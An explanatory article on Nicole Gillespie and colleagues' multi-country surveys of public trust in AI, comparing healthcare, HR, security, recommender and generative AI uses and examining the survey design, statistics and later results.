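# Nicole Gillespie's findings on how trust in AI varies by application domain

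## How did Gillespie's surveys compare trust in different uses of AI?

Nicole Gillespie is an Australian management scholar who studies trust in organisations and technology. She holds the Chair of Trust at Melbourne Business School and was previously a professor of management at the University of Queensland. Since 2020 she and her colleague Steve Lockey have run large surveys on what the public thinks of artificial intelligence. The surveys ask about AI in general and about particular applications, such as systems that help doctors diagnose disease or help managers decide whom to hire. People trust AI more in healthcare than in human resources.

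The series has four waves. Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis (2020) surveyed 2,575 Australians in June and July 2020 for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The next survey covered more than 6,000 people in Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. The University of Queensland's *Trust issues* (2021) presented it as a guide for organisations that want the public to trust their AI. The team published that survey in 2021 but treats the answers as a 2020 baseline in later comparisons.

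The third wave, the University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), surveyed 17,193 people in September and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It covered 17 countries: the original five plus Brazil, China, Estonia, Finland, France, India, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea. The team chose countries that led their region in AI activity and readiness. The fourth wave, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with a little over 1,000 in each country. The third wave is the most useful for comparing domains because it covered five use cases in 17 countries with a single survey design.

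KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, has been the universities' partner throughout. An Australian Government grant and a grant tied to a KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust funded the 2022 survey. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne paid for the 2024–25 survey, which also drew on a research partnership between the university and KPMG Australia. KPMG staff also advised on the surveys. The Queensland team says it led the design, conduct, analysis and reporting in 2022, and the Melbourne team describes its research as independent. The partnership also produced a report telling organisations how to achieve trustworthy AI, and a consulting firm gains commercially if the public wants more assurance about AI. It is harder to see what KPMG would gain from people trusting AI more in healthcare than in hiring, so the funding is a smaller worry for the comparison between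 domains than for the surveys' advice to business.

### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

Gillespie defines trust as "a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system" that comes from expecting the system to work well. The definition comes from research on trust between people. The surveys cover two forms of vulnerability, each of which involves taking a risk. Reliance is willingness to act on a system's output, such as a recommendation or decision. Information sharing is willingness to provide the personal data a system needs to do its job.

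The 2022 survey measured trust with eight items, each asking how willing the respondent is to do something, such as rely on information from the system or share relevant information about themselves so that it can perform a service. Answers run over seven points, from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". The team counts the top three points, which start at "somewhat willing", as willing, the bottom three as unwilling, and the midpoint, "neither willing nor unwilling", as ambivalent. The headlines often make trust look lower by adding the ambivalent to the unwilling. For example, the 61% of people whom the team found wary of AI in 2022 include everyone at the midpoint.

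Perceived trustworthiness is a belief about the system, which a person can hold without taking any risk. The 2022 scale had 14 items asking how much people agree that a system is able, beneficial, and safe or ethical, such as that AI applications produce accurate output or are safe and secure to use. A person can agree with both statements and still decline to upload a medical history. Gillespie and colleagues give this as the reason trustworthiness scores are usually higher than trust scores. The two are still strongly correlated, at 0.79 in the 2024–25 data.

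The surveys measured acceptance separately from trust, using three items on how far a person accepts, approves of and embraces the use of the application. Accepting a technology doesn't require taking a personal risk, and people may put up with one that they would rather not depend on. Trust and acceptance correlated at 0.70 in 2024–25.

Percentages from the three scales are not quite comparable. In the 2024–25 data, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, 58% saw it as trustworthy and 72% accepted it. But acceptance uses a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely", and the 72% includes everyone who chose the middle answer, "moderately", while the 46% excludes people who chose the middle answer on the trust scale. Only 33% accepted AI "highly" or "completely". Part of the gap between acceptance and trust therefore comes from the team's choice of cutoffs, and the data do not show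 that a large majority embraces a technology that most of them refuse to trust. Comparisons between use cases on a single scale avoid this problem because the same cutoffs apply to each.

### What a respondent saw

Respondents in 2022 first answered questions about their own understanding of AI, then read a definition of the term from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose wording many governments have adopted. To compare uses, the survey then assigned each person at random to only one of five use cases: Healthcare AI, Security AI, Human Resources AI, Recommender AI or AI in general. Each person read a short description of that use case's purpose and how it works, then answered questions on trust, trustworthiness and acceptance for that use only.

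In the Healthcare AI description, doctors use a system that compares a patient's data, such as symptoms, test results, family history and age, with large datasets from many other patients. The results help them decide on diagnosis and treatment. The description gives cancer as an example of what the system might detect.

Human Resources AI collects data on workers and their performance over time and looks for qualities associated with doing well in a job or staying in it. Managers use the output to decide on hiring and promotion. The survey's description also mentions predicting who is most likely to quit, which is more useful to the employer than to the employee.

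Security AI informs decisions about public safety and security. It lets police and other security bodies search data about the general public for people who may pose a threat, so most people whose data it uses have not asked for the service. Recommender AI tailors services to consumers. An online service uses a customer's past behaviour to decide which products or content to show next, so the person whose data it uses also receives the recommendation.

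Respondents were judging these descriptions, which differ in several respects at once, so any gap in trust between them is hard to explain. The descriptions are also fairly favorable. The healthcare text mentions improving diagnosis and the human resources text mentions finding the most suitable applicants, but neither mentions errors, bias or data leaks, at least in the 2024–25 wording. The surveys therefore measure trust in a system that works roughly as its makers intend. Gillespie and colleagues based the descriptions on systems already in use and consulted people who work in each field.

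The fifth use case, AI in general, is a baseline for the other four. It shows how people respond when they aren't told what the system is for, and it lets readers compare the results with other polls that ask only about "AI". The general question can't replace the specific ones, because the answers can differ. When Lockey and colleagues surveyed Australians in mid-2020, 39% were unwilling to trust AI systems in general, compared with 46% for specific applications. In the 2024–25 survey, every respondent read a list of common examples before the questions began, including credit card fraud detection, self-driving cars and help with diagnosing disease, so people assigned to AI in general may have been thinking of any of these.

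### What random allocation can and cannot do

The survey randomly allocated people to the use of AI they answered about. If people had chosen for themselves, those interested in medicine might have picked healthcare, and a higher score for healthcare could have reflected the people rather than the use. With thousands of people randomly allocated to each group, the groups will be nearly alike in age, education, nationality and general attitude to technology, and in traits that nobody measured. If average trust differs between the Healthcare and Human Resources groups by more than chance allows, the difference must come from what the two groups read.

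The between-subjects design, in which each person rates one use case, also prevents a person's rating of one use from affecting their rating of another. Someone who rates five uses in a row will start to compare them, and may rate hiring lower because medicine came just before it.

Because each respondent read about only one use of AI, nobody ranked the uses against each other. The data therefore can't show how many people trust AI with a diagnosis but not with a job application. An average gap between two uses could come from a minority who feel very differently about them or from nearly everyone feeling slightly differently, and the survey can't show which. The groups also judged AI by different standards. People who read about healthcare may have compared the system with their doctor, and people who read about recommendations may have compared it with a shop assistant, so "somewhat willing"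 need not mean the same thing in both groups.

Splitting the sample also makes the groups smaller. An even split of the 2022 sample puts about 3,400 people in each use case worldwide, but only about 200 per use case in each country. If these were simple random samples, the margin of error on a difference between two use cases would be at most about 2.4 percentage points for the whole sample and about 10 points within a single country. A five-point gap in the whole sample is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the same gap in Finland alone could easily be.

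Random allocation does not correct for an unrepresentative sample. The respondents came from online research panels, and the team matched them to national statistics on age, gender and region. But in 2024–25, the samples in emerging economies tended to contain a higher share of university graduates than the population, and those from China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban. These differences can raise or lower the level of trust in every use case. They distort the comparison between use cases only if the over-represented people rank the uses differently from everyone else, which is possible but a narrower concern.

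### How large a difference had to be

In a sample of 17,193 almost any difference will pass a test of statistical significance. The 2022 report therefore applied two conditions. A difference had to have a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than once in a hundred times. It also had to reach an omega-squared of at least 0.01. Omega-squared is an effect size: it estimates what share of all the variation in people's answers goes with the group they were in. For a comparison of several groups the formula is

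ω² = (SS_between − df_between × MS_within) / (SS_total + MS_within)

where SS_between is the variation between the group averages, SS_total is the variation in all the answers, MS_within is the average variation inside the groups, and df_between is the number of groups minus one. The subtraction removes the variation between averages that chance would produce even if the use case made no difference.

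The second condition is harder to meet than the first. With 3,400 people per group, a gap of about 0.06 standard deviations between two use cases would be enough for p below 0.01. That gap would account for roughly 0.001 of the variation in trust, a tenth of the 0.01 required. Reaching 0.01 takes a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is still a small effect. By the usual benchmarks, an effect is small if it accounts for a 0.01 share of the variation, medium at 0.06 and large at 0.14. A domain difference that meets both conditions is real and worth reporting, but most of the variation in trust may still be between people who read the same description.

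### What changed from wave to wave

The use cases changed between surveys. The 2020 Australian survey covered policing, financial investment, healthcare and human resources, and the five-country survey kept only healthcare and human resources. The 2022 survey added security and recommender systems, and the 2024–25 survey replaced those two with generative AI.

| Use case | Australia, 2020 | Five countries, 2020 baseline | 17 countries, 2022 | 47 countries, 2024–25 |
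|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Healthcare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policing or security | Policing | No | Security | No |
| Financial investment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Recommender | No | No | Yes | No |
| Generative AI | No | No | No | Yes |

Only healthcare, human resources and AI in general appear in every survey in the series. The surveys covered recommender systems and security only once, in September and October 2022, unless the Australian question on policing counts as security.

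In 2024–25, Gillespie and colleagues again randomly assigned each person to one use case, now out of four, in groups of about equal size. They shortened the scales to seven items for trust and nine for perceived trustworthiness, and replaced the definition of AI. In 2020, Austral
ns had read about computer systems that do things that usually require human intelligence. The new definition, adapted from the OECD, describes machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. To compare 2022 with 2024–25, the team used only the three use cases that both surveys shared and recalculated the scores from items that had stayed the same or nearly the same. The two samples contain different people, so the comparison can show a trend in a population but not whether any individual's views changed.

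The reporting rule also became stricter. For differences between use cases, countries or groups of people, the 2025 report required p below 0.001 and a partial eta-squared of at least 0.03. In samples of this size, partial eta-squared is almost the same as omega-squared. For two groups of equal size, the new threshold corresponds to a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 under the old one. A difference between domains could therefore be as large as it was in 2022 and still go unreported in 2025, so its absence from the later report is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

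## Which uses of AI did people trust most and least in 2022?

In September and October 2022, people across the 17 countries were most willing to trust AI in healthcare and least willing to trust it in human resources. In every group, including the one that read about healthcare, more than half were ambivalent or unwilling.

| Use case | Willing to trust | Ambivalent | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
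| Healthcare AI | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| Security AI | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| AI in general | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Recommender AI | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Human Resources AI | 34% | 31% | 35% |

The share of ambivalent people varied little from one use to another, so the differences were in the shares of willing and unwilling people. Willing people outnumbered unwilling people by 19 percentage points in the Healthcare group, while unwilling people outnumbered willing people by one point in the HR group. Both average scores were still close to the scale's midpoint of 4, at 4.3 for Healthcare AI and 3.9 for HR AI.

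The 39% for AI in general is almost the same as the 38.5% average for the four specific uses. A poll about only "AI" in general would have measured the overall level of trust about right, but not how much trust varied by use.

### How large is the gap?

Trust in healthcare AI and HR AI differed by ten points, but trust varied far more between countries. In the country summaries that the University of Queensland and KPMG published from the same survey, 16% of Finns and 75% of Indians were willing to trust AI, a gap of 59 points. This range is wider partly because the survey covered 17 countries and only five uses of AI, which leaves more room for extremes. But even without the four emerging economies (Brazil, China, India and South Africa), the range was 29 points, from 16% in Finland to 45% in Singapore.

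Trust in AI can also vary by age and education within a country. In Australia, the University of Queensland and KPMG found that 42% of Millennials and Generation X trusted AI, compared with 25% of older people. They also found that 42% of Australians with a university education trusted AI, compared with 27% of those without a degree.

The country figures are harder to interpret than the gap between uses, because countries differ in who joins online panels and perhaps in how readily people choose the high end of a scale. Finland had the lowest trust, yet 63% of Finns accepted AI. In Australia, twice the share of people were willing to trust it (34%), but only 55% accepted it. Since respondents were randomly allocated to uses, these national differences can't explain why healthcare scored higher than HR.

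The percentages also allow a rough estimate of the effect size. If trust scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the averages must be about 0.26 standard deviations apart for 44% of one group and 34% of the other to score above the same cutoff. The unwilling shares, 25% and 35%, imply a gap of about 0.29. A gap of that size accounts for about 2% of the variation in trust among people in the two groups, which is above the team's 1% threshold but small by the usual benchmarks.

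A random person from the Healthcare group would have a higher trust score than a random person from the HR group about 58% of the time. If trust did not differ between the two uses, the figure would be 50%. A random Indian would have a higher score than a random Finn 88% of the time.

### How certain is the ranking?

The usual margin of error for a difference between two percentages, at 95% confidence, is

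1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With about 3,400 people in each group and shares of 0.44 and 0.34, the margin is 2.3 percentage points, so the gap between Healthcare AI and HR AI is probably between 8 and 12 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for it.

Some of the other positions in the ranking are less certain. Healthcare AI's four-point lead over Security AI is larger than the margin, but the one-point gap between Security AI and AI in general is well within it, and the two-point gap between Recommender AI and HR AI is just within it. It is safer to say that healthcare came first and that HR and recommender systems were close together at the bottom than to treat the table as five distinct ranks.

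The formula treats the respondents as a simple random sample, but people choose to join online panels. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2016) warned in its guidance on such samples that the formula gives too small a margin in many surveys, if not most. Researchers who use it for an online panel must also assume that matching or weighting has removed any relevant difference between the panel and the public. Some pollsters object to the practice altogether. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk at an AAPOR conference, Gary Langer (2026) quoted the association's description of such margins as "misleading". AAPOR's current code allows them if researchers describe their model and how they validated its assumptions.

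Even without that assumption, the margin for the comparison between uses describes how much chance in the random allocation could have shifted the gap among the people who took part.

Careless and fraudulent answers are another problem with online panels. Langer cited a 2024 survey on churchgoing in which YouGov, the polling firm, later found enough fraudulent respondents to shift the main result by a few points. In Gillespie's comparison, such respondents would probably make the gap in trust between medicine and hiring look smaller than it is, because people who click through without reading the description tend to give the same answers for either use. If a tenth of respondents did this in 2022, the gap among everyone else would be about 11 points instead of 10.

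### Did the gap appear in every country?

With about 200 respondents per use case in a single country, the same formula gives a margin of error of about 9.5 points. If the observed gap in a country is ten points, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 19.5 points.

Gillespie and her colleagues found a "meaningful" gap between trust in AI in healthcare and in HR in only eight of the 17 countries: Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Estonia, Israel, South Korea, Japan and China. Overall willingness to trust AI was low or middling in the first seven, from 16% in Finland to 35% in Germany, but it was 67% in China. The nine countries without a meaningful gap were Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

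Small samples could have produced the two lists even without a cultural difference between them. With 200 people in each group, a gap must reach about 0.26 standard deviations to have a p-value below 0.01. The gap in the whole sample is about that size or slightly larger. If the true gap were identical in all 17 countries, the measured gap would therefore exceed the threshold in roughly half of them by chance, which is close to what the team found. This calculation assumes a simple test of two groups, and fewer countries would pass a stricter test.

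The result is therefore weak evidence that Britons or Indians trust the two uses equally, or that the eight countries differ from the others. A repeat of the survey with the same sample sizes might well produce a different list. Researchers would need several times as many respondents in each country to find out whether the gap varies by country.

The published summaries leave out this uncertainty. In their key findings, the University of Queensland and KPMG called HR the "least trusted and accepted" use of AI and healthcare the most, without mentioning the eight countries. This is right for the average across the whole sample, although the difference in trust between HR and recommender systems is within the margin of error. But a British reader could easily take it as a finding about Britain, where the gap did not meet the team's own standard. The country summaries don't help, because they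 give one trust figure per country and don't break it down by use.

### Relying on AI and sharing data with it

The ranking changes a great deal when the two parts of the trust score, reliance and information sharing, are separate.

| Use case | Willing to rely on it | Willing to share information | Sharing minus reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare AI | 38% | 50% | +12 points |
| Security AI | 46% | 37% | −9 points |
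| AI in general | 44% | 37% | −7 points |
| Recommender AI | 42% | 32% | −10 points |
| Human Resources AI | 36% | 36% | 0 points |

Healthcare AI ranked first overall because half of the people asked about it were willing to share information with it, 13 points more than for any other use. On reliance alone, it ranked fourth, behind Security AI, Recommender AI and AI in general. Only HR AI scored lower, by two points, which is within the margin of error.

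The gap in trust between healthcare AI and HR AI comes almost entirely from people's willingness to share their information, which differed by 14 points between the two uses. Their willingness to rely on the AI differed by two points. People were less willing to share information with a recommender system than with HR AI.

The ranking therefore depends on how much weight each kind of willingness receives. If the overall score were a weighted average of these percentages, Healthcare AI and Security AI would tie when reliance made up about 62% of the total weight, and Security AI would come first if reliance counted for any more. This is only an approximation, because the team averaged people's scores and not percentages, but it shows that a survey with more questions about acting on AI output could have ranked Security AI first without any change in public opinion.

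The 2022 results suggest that hospital patients would be fairly open to sharing their records to help an AI system with diagnosis, but give much less reason to expect that patients would act on its findings. In the Healthcare group, 62% were ambivalent or unwilling to rely on the system, even though the description they had read said that doctors would use its output to make the decision.

Gillespie and her colleagues suggest that people are more willing to share information in healthcare because they routinely share it with healthcare providers. Patients already describe their symptoms and medical histories at most appointments, so giving the same information to an AI system may not seem new. If so, part of healthcare's lead comes from habits that people formed with doctors and would have even if the doctor used no AI. Researchers could test this by asking a comparison group how willing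 they would be to give the same data to a doctor who didn't use AI.

Routine can't be the whole explanation, though. People usually give data to online shops and streaming services more often than they see a doctor, yet of the five use cases, they were least willing to share data with Recommender AI. Employees also routinely give personal details to their employers, but only 36% of the HR group were willing to share. If routine matters, it must combine with something else about medical care, such as confidentiality or the direct benefit to the patient.

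The reliance figures also need careful interpretation because the risks of relying on AI differ by application. Relying on a mistaken diagnosis could harm a patient's health, while relying on a bad recommendation wastes a little of a shopper's money or time. Police act on the output of Security AI, and most members of the public would never use it to make a decision themselves. People may therefore have been more willing to rely on recommender and security systems because they saw less at stake for themselves, not because they thought those systems worked better.

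### Which uses did people see as trustworthy?

HR AI was also rated the least trustworthy of the five uses in most of the 17 countries. Any one of these rankings could be due to chance, but chance would rarely produce so many. If people everywhere saw the five uses as equally trustworthy, HR AI would come last in three or four countries on average, and in nine or more less than 1% of the time. The rankings are therefore stronger evidence that doubts about HR AI are widespread than the count of eight countries is that they are confined to a few.

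In their summary, the University of Queensland and KPMG wrote that people tend to have faith in AI's capability and helpfulness but are more sceptical of its safety, security and fairness. This was true of Security AI, Recommender AI and AI in general, but people rated the safety and ethics of Healthcare AI and HR AI about as highly as their ability and benefit.

People in most countries rated HR AI the least trustworthy use overall, and they rated its ability and benefit no higher than its safety. The other uses had higher overall ratings, and three of them were rated higher still on ability and benefit, so that is where HR AI was furthest behind those three. People seem to have doubted that software can pick out good employees, or that it would help anyone like them if it could, at least as much as they worried that it would be unfair. An employer that addressed only the worry about fairness,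 for example by publishing a bias audit, would leave much of this doubt in place.

The low scores for HR AI do not seem to reflect a general dislike of AI at work. Elsewhere in the 2022 survey, the University of Queensland and KPMG found that 55% of people were comfortable with AI that automates tasks, assists workers or informs managers' decisions, as long as managers did not use it for human resources and people management. People even preferred some AI involvement in work decisions to humans deciding alone, provided that humans kept control.

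## Has the pattern held in later surveys and in other researchers' work?

Healthcare was still the most trusted use of AI in Gillespie's latest survey, conducted from November 2024 to January 2025, and human resources was still the least trusted. The gap between them was ten percentage points, the same as in 2022. But healthcare's lead had narrowed between 2020 and 2022 in the countries that both surveys covered.

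### From 2020 to 2022

The University of Queensland and KPMG compared the 2020 baseline answers from five countries with answers from the same countries in September and October 2022. On the seven-point scale, average trust in AI in general rose from 3.7 to 4.0, and in HR AI from 3.5 to 3.8. Trust in healthcare AI did not change meaningfully, except in Germany.

Healthcare AI's lead over HR AI in trust therefore shrank by up to 0.3 points in the other four countries. It may have shrunk by less, because trust in Healthcare AI could have risen slightly without meeting the team's standard for a meaningful change. Trust in HR AI was 0.2 points lower than trust in AI in general in both years.

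The two surveys had different respondents, so a change in who joined the panels could have raised or lowered trust. But such a change would probably have affected all three uses, since each survey randomly assigned respondents to the uses. It can't easily explain why trust rose for two uses and barely changed for the third.

The narrowing also fits the 2022 country results, in which only Germany, out of the five countries, had a meaningful gap between healthcare and HR, although that could be due to chance in such a small sample.

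### The 2024–25 results

In 2024–25 Gillespie and colleagues asked about generative AI for the first time, describing it as systems that create text, images, audio and video from a user's prompts.

| Use case | Willing to trust | Ambivalent | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare AI | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| AI in general | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Generative AI | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| Human Resources AI | 42% | 19% | 39% |

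The main result is that people trusted AI more in healthcare than in the other three uses. Healthcare led AI in general by seven percentage points. That is far more than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 1.3 points if the roughly 12,000 people asked about each use are treated as a simple random sample. HR's last place is less certain, because it was only two points behind generative AI. Gillespie and colleagues describe trust in HR AI, generative AI and AI in general as similar, with average scores between 3.9 and 4.0, compared with 4.3 for healthcare.

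The gap between healthcare and HR was about as large as in 2022, even allowing for differences in how people used the scale. It was about 0.25 standard deviations, whether estimated from the share of willing people or the share of unwilling people, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 in 2022. A gap of that size accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in trust among people in the two groups. The team reported healthcare's lead even though 1.5% is half their 3% threshold for reporting a difference. The 1.5% figure is a rough estimate, and the team may have calculated a higher one from the full scores.

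Differences between countries were again much larger. Across all four uses, 79% of Nigerians and 25% of Finns were willing to trust AI.

The survey left out Security AI and Recommender AI, so it can't show whether their 2022 positions lasted.

### Sharing data and relying on the output

In 2022, healthcare owed its first place to people's willingness to share information, not to reliance. The 2024–25 results look different.

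Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of the Healthcare group were willing to share information with the system and 48% were willing to rely on its output. People were also more willing to share information than to rely on output across the other applications. In 2022, by contrast, people were more willing to rely on AI in general than to share information with it.

Healthcare probably now leads on reliance too, at 48%. Overall trust in the other systems ranged from 42% to 45%, and their reliance figures were probably lower than that if people were less willing to rely on them than to share data with them. In that case, healthcare's first place would no longer depend on how willingness to rely and willingness to share data are weighted, whereas in 2022 it did.

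However, the change may come from the shortened trust scale, which includes an item that directly measures willingness to "trust AI systems". Changing the items on sharing could make people look more willing to share even if their views stayed the same.

### Experience with each use

People trusted AI in healthcare most but had the least experience with it. Only 18% of the Healthcare group said they had such experience, compared with 21% for AI in human resources, 50% for generative AI and 59% for AI systems in general. Most people who rated healthcare AI were therefore judging a description or their own idea of it, rather than a system they had knowingly encountered. The same was true of human resources AI, which people trusted less.

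Gillespie and colleagues asked people with experience of an AI application whether they had seen particular benefits from it. For AI in healthcare and HR, 62% to 64% said they had experienced or observed increased fairness, compared with 41% to 42% for generative AI and AI in general. Lower costs or better use of resources were also reported more often for healthcare and HR (68% to 74%) than for generative AI and AI in general (59% to 60%).

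The fairness result is surprising for HR AI, the least trusted of the four. One possible reason is that people in emerging economies, who report more benefits from AI, made up a larger share of those with experience of HR AI. They were about twice as likely as people in advanced economies to have experienced AI in HR (31% compared with 15%), while the difference for AI in general was smaller (68% compared with 55%).

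But the difference in who answered can explain only a little of the result. People in emerging economies would make up about 54% of those with experience of HR AI and 41% of those with experience of AI in general. Across all uses, 66% of people with experience of AI in emerging economies and 43% in advanced economies reported increased fairness. The difference would therefore add only about three points to the HR figure, which was at least 20 points higher than the figure for AI in general.

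The question may also suit some uses better than others. A hiring system can treat applicants more or less fairly, but someone who uses a chatbot to draft an email has little reason to think about fairness. The people who know that an employer used AI in hiring may also be the managers who chose the system rather than the applicants it assessed, so the high figure does not show that applicants found HR AI fair.

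### Did healthcare lead in every country?

Healthcare was the most trusted of the four AI uses in 42 of the 47 countries. If people had trusted all four equally, healthcare would have come first in about 12 countries by chance.

The five exceptions are weak evidence that people in those countries see healthcare differently, because each country had only about 257 people per use case. Even if healthcare's true lead were the same in every country as in the whole sample, another use would come first in about four countries by chance.

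The later result is consistent with the 2022 count of only eight countries with a meaningful gap between healthcare and HR. Healthcare can come first in a country by a single point, so the later result shows that its lead is widespread, but not that it is large in each country.

Healthcare also led in both emerging and advanced economies. The survey covered 17 emerging economies and 30 advanced ones, and healthcare came first in all but five of them, so it led in at least 12 of the emerging economies and 25 of the advanced ones.

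It is less clear whether the gap in trust between uses differs between emerging and advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies and 39% in advanced economies were willing to trust AI, but these figures combine all four uses, so they don't show how large the gap between healthcare and HR is in either group.

### Did trust in healthcare and HR rise after 2022?

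Trust fell between the 2022 and 2024–25 surveys when Gillespie's team compared only the 17 countries and three uses that both covered. In the full tables, trust in Healthcare AI rises from 44% to 52% and trust in HR AI from 34% to 42%, but comparing those figures is misleading because the later survey added 30 countries.

In that comparison, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024, and the share who saw it as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The share worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, most sharply in Japan, from 43% to 21%. In Finland and South Korea, the average score stayed the same.

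The percentages in the two reports also seem to be based on different scoring. In the original 2022 results, the reliance figures for healthcare, HR and AI in general average about 39%, but the later report gives 52% for the same three uses that year. The team's recalculation of the scores may explain some of the difference.

The 2024–25 survey may also have used different cutoffs to sort average scores into willing, ambivalent and unwilling. The ambivalent share fell from about a third in the 2022 results to under a fifth in 2024–25. For healthcare, the willing and unwilling shares both rose while the average score stayed at 4.3. A narrower ambivalent category would produce this pattern, although the added countries could have contributed. It is therefore safer to compare two uses within one survey than to compare the percentages for one use between surveys.

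The like-for-like figures combine healthcare, HR and AI in general, so they show that trust fell overall, but not whether it fell more for healthcare or for HR.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trust fell because people used AI more, especially generative AI, and learned its limits. If they are right, Healthcare AI, which few people have knowingly encountered, should have lost less trust than AI in general, widening its lead. That lead was five points in 2022 and seven in 2024–25, which fits the explanation, but chance alone could produce a two-point change, and the two figures cover different sets of countries.

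### Other researchers' polls

Polls by other organisations could show whether the ranking of domains depends on Gillespie's questions, but a poll on AI in general is little help because it doesn't compare domains. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* cites a spring 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that asked people how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In every country surveyed except Israel and South Korea, people were more often concerned than excited.

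The South Korean result agrees with Gillespie's, since South Korea was the only one of her 17 countries where excitement about AI rose between 2022 and 2024, from 57% to 75%. The Israeli result fits less well, because the share of Israelis in her surveys who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 68% to 52%, one of the largest falls. People can be excited about a technology and still doubt it, so both findings may be right. Neither finding shows how people compare AI in medicine with AI in hiring.

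A British poll from 2026 comes closer to the comparison between domains. The research firm Censuswide asked 1,000 members of the public whether they trusted various organisations to use AI responsibly. Appian, a software company, commissioned the poll. Health Tech World's *NHS most trusted for responsible AI use in UK* gives these results:

| Organisation | Trust it to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|
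| National Health Service (NHS) | 63% |
| Retailers | 60% |
| Banks | 55% |
| Technology companies | 54% |
| Local councils | 44% |
| Central government | 39% |

Healthcare came first here too, even though the question was about an organisation's conduct rather than willingness to depend on a system. This lends some support to Gillespie's finding in a country where her 2022 survey found no meaningful gap between healthcare and HR. But the NHS was only three points ahead of retailers, which could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000.

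The rest of the order differs from Gillespie's. Retailers ranked second in the British poll, while Recommender AI, which many online shops use, was near the bottom of her 2022 ranking. Central government came last of the six, while Security AI, which police and other public bodies use, came second in her survey.

Both rankings could be right despite these differences. A shopper may trust a retailer to behave responsibly but still not want to give it more personal data, and that reluctance was the main reason for Recommender AI's low score. Central government does much besides policing, and a person may distrust ministers but trust the police. The two surveys also covered different countries in different years.

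The British poll therefore supports healthcare's place at the top, but not the order of the uses below it. It has no figures on hiring, so it doesn't show whether HR AI belongs at the bottom.

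## Why does trust differ between uses, and does her explanation hold?

Gillespie argues that people trust medical AI more because they stand to gain from it and because doctors use it. A more precise diagnosis directly benefits the patient, and people in most countries trust medical professionals. HR AI mainly serves the organisation. An employer gains from picking better staff even if most applicants get nothing from the system.

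The University of Queensland and KPMG also concluded more broadly from the 2022 results that trust depends on the benefits, risks, norms and safeguards of each use. In *A survey of over 17,000 people indicates only half of us are...*, a 2023 article for the website The Conversation, Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues wrote more simply that trust depends on the AI's purpose. This explanation is probably true, but it would fit almost any ranking. If people had trusted policing AI most, the benefit to public safety could have explained it. The narrower claim about patients and doctors is more useful because the data could show it to be wrong.

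### The explanation in 2025

After the 2024–25 survey, Gillespie and colleagues again attributed the higher trust in healthcare AI to the direct benefit of better diagnosis and treatment, combined with trust in medical professionals. They added that trust can depend on people's confidence in the organisation deploying the system. This explanation accounts for higher trust in healthcare but not lower trust in HR, which fits the newer results, where only healthcare stood out.

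Generative AI is a problem for the claim that direct benefits raise trust. People choose to use it for their own purposes, yet they trusted it about as little as HR AI. This may be because help with an email is worth far less than an early cancer diagnosis, or because people have seen generative AI make mistakes. Both reasons are plausible, but they complicate the explanation, since a direct benefit would then raise trust only if it is large, or only if experience hasn't already lowered expectations.

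The part of her explanation about who uses the AI holds up better, at least in advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues asked how much confidence people had in various institutions to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. At least 78% of people in advanced economies had moderate or high confidence in healthcare institutions, compared with 64% for big technology companies and 60% for commercial organisations such as retailers and banks. Trust in the applications follows the same order, with healthcare AI first, generative AI second and HR AI third, if technology companies are matched to generative AI and commercial organisations to employers.

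The match is weaker in emerging economies, where 84% had moderate or high confidence in big technology companies, about the same as for healthcare institutions and universities. If confidence in the institution explained the whole gap, people there should trust generative AI about as much as healthcare AI. But healthcare was still the most trusted use in most emerging economies. Its lead may have been small, so a better test would be whether its lead over generative AI is smaller in countries where people trust technology companies as much as hospitals.

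### Do people expect less from HR AI?

The 2022 survey offers some direct support for the benefit explanation. In many countries, people expected fewer benefits from HR AI than from other uses, and in several they were less likely to think its benefits outweigh its risks.

Because participants were randomly allocated, reading about HR AI probably caused both the lower expectations and the lower trust. But this doesn't prove that people trusted HR AI less because they expected less from it. Someone who dislikes the idea of software scoring job applicants may give low ratings on both questions for that reason alone.

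The 2024–25 list of 12 possible benefits included improved efficiency and reduced costs but did not specify who would gain. A respondent could expect HR AI to save employers a lot of money and still see no benefit for applicants. The question on the balance of benefits and risks, which the team used in both 2022 and 2024–25, is closer to Gillespie's explanation because it asked people to compare them "for you personally". In 2022, HR AI did worse in fewer countries on this question than on expected benefits, although answers to a single question are noisier than an average over a list.

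### Comfort with AI at work

The 2022 survey also asked people how comfortable they were with AI for several purposes at work:

| Purpose | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Helping employees do their tasks | 65% |
| Recruitment | 48% |
| Evaluating performance | 47% |
| Monitoring employees | 41% |

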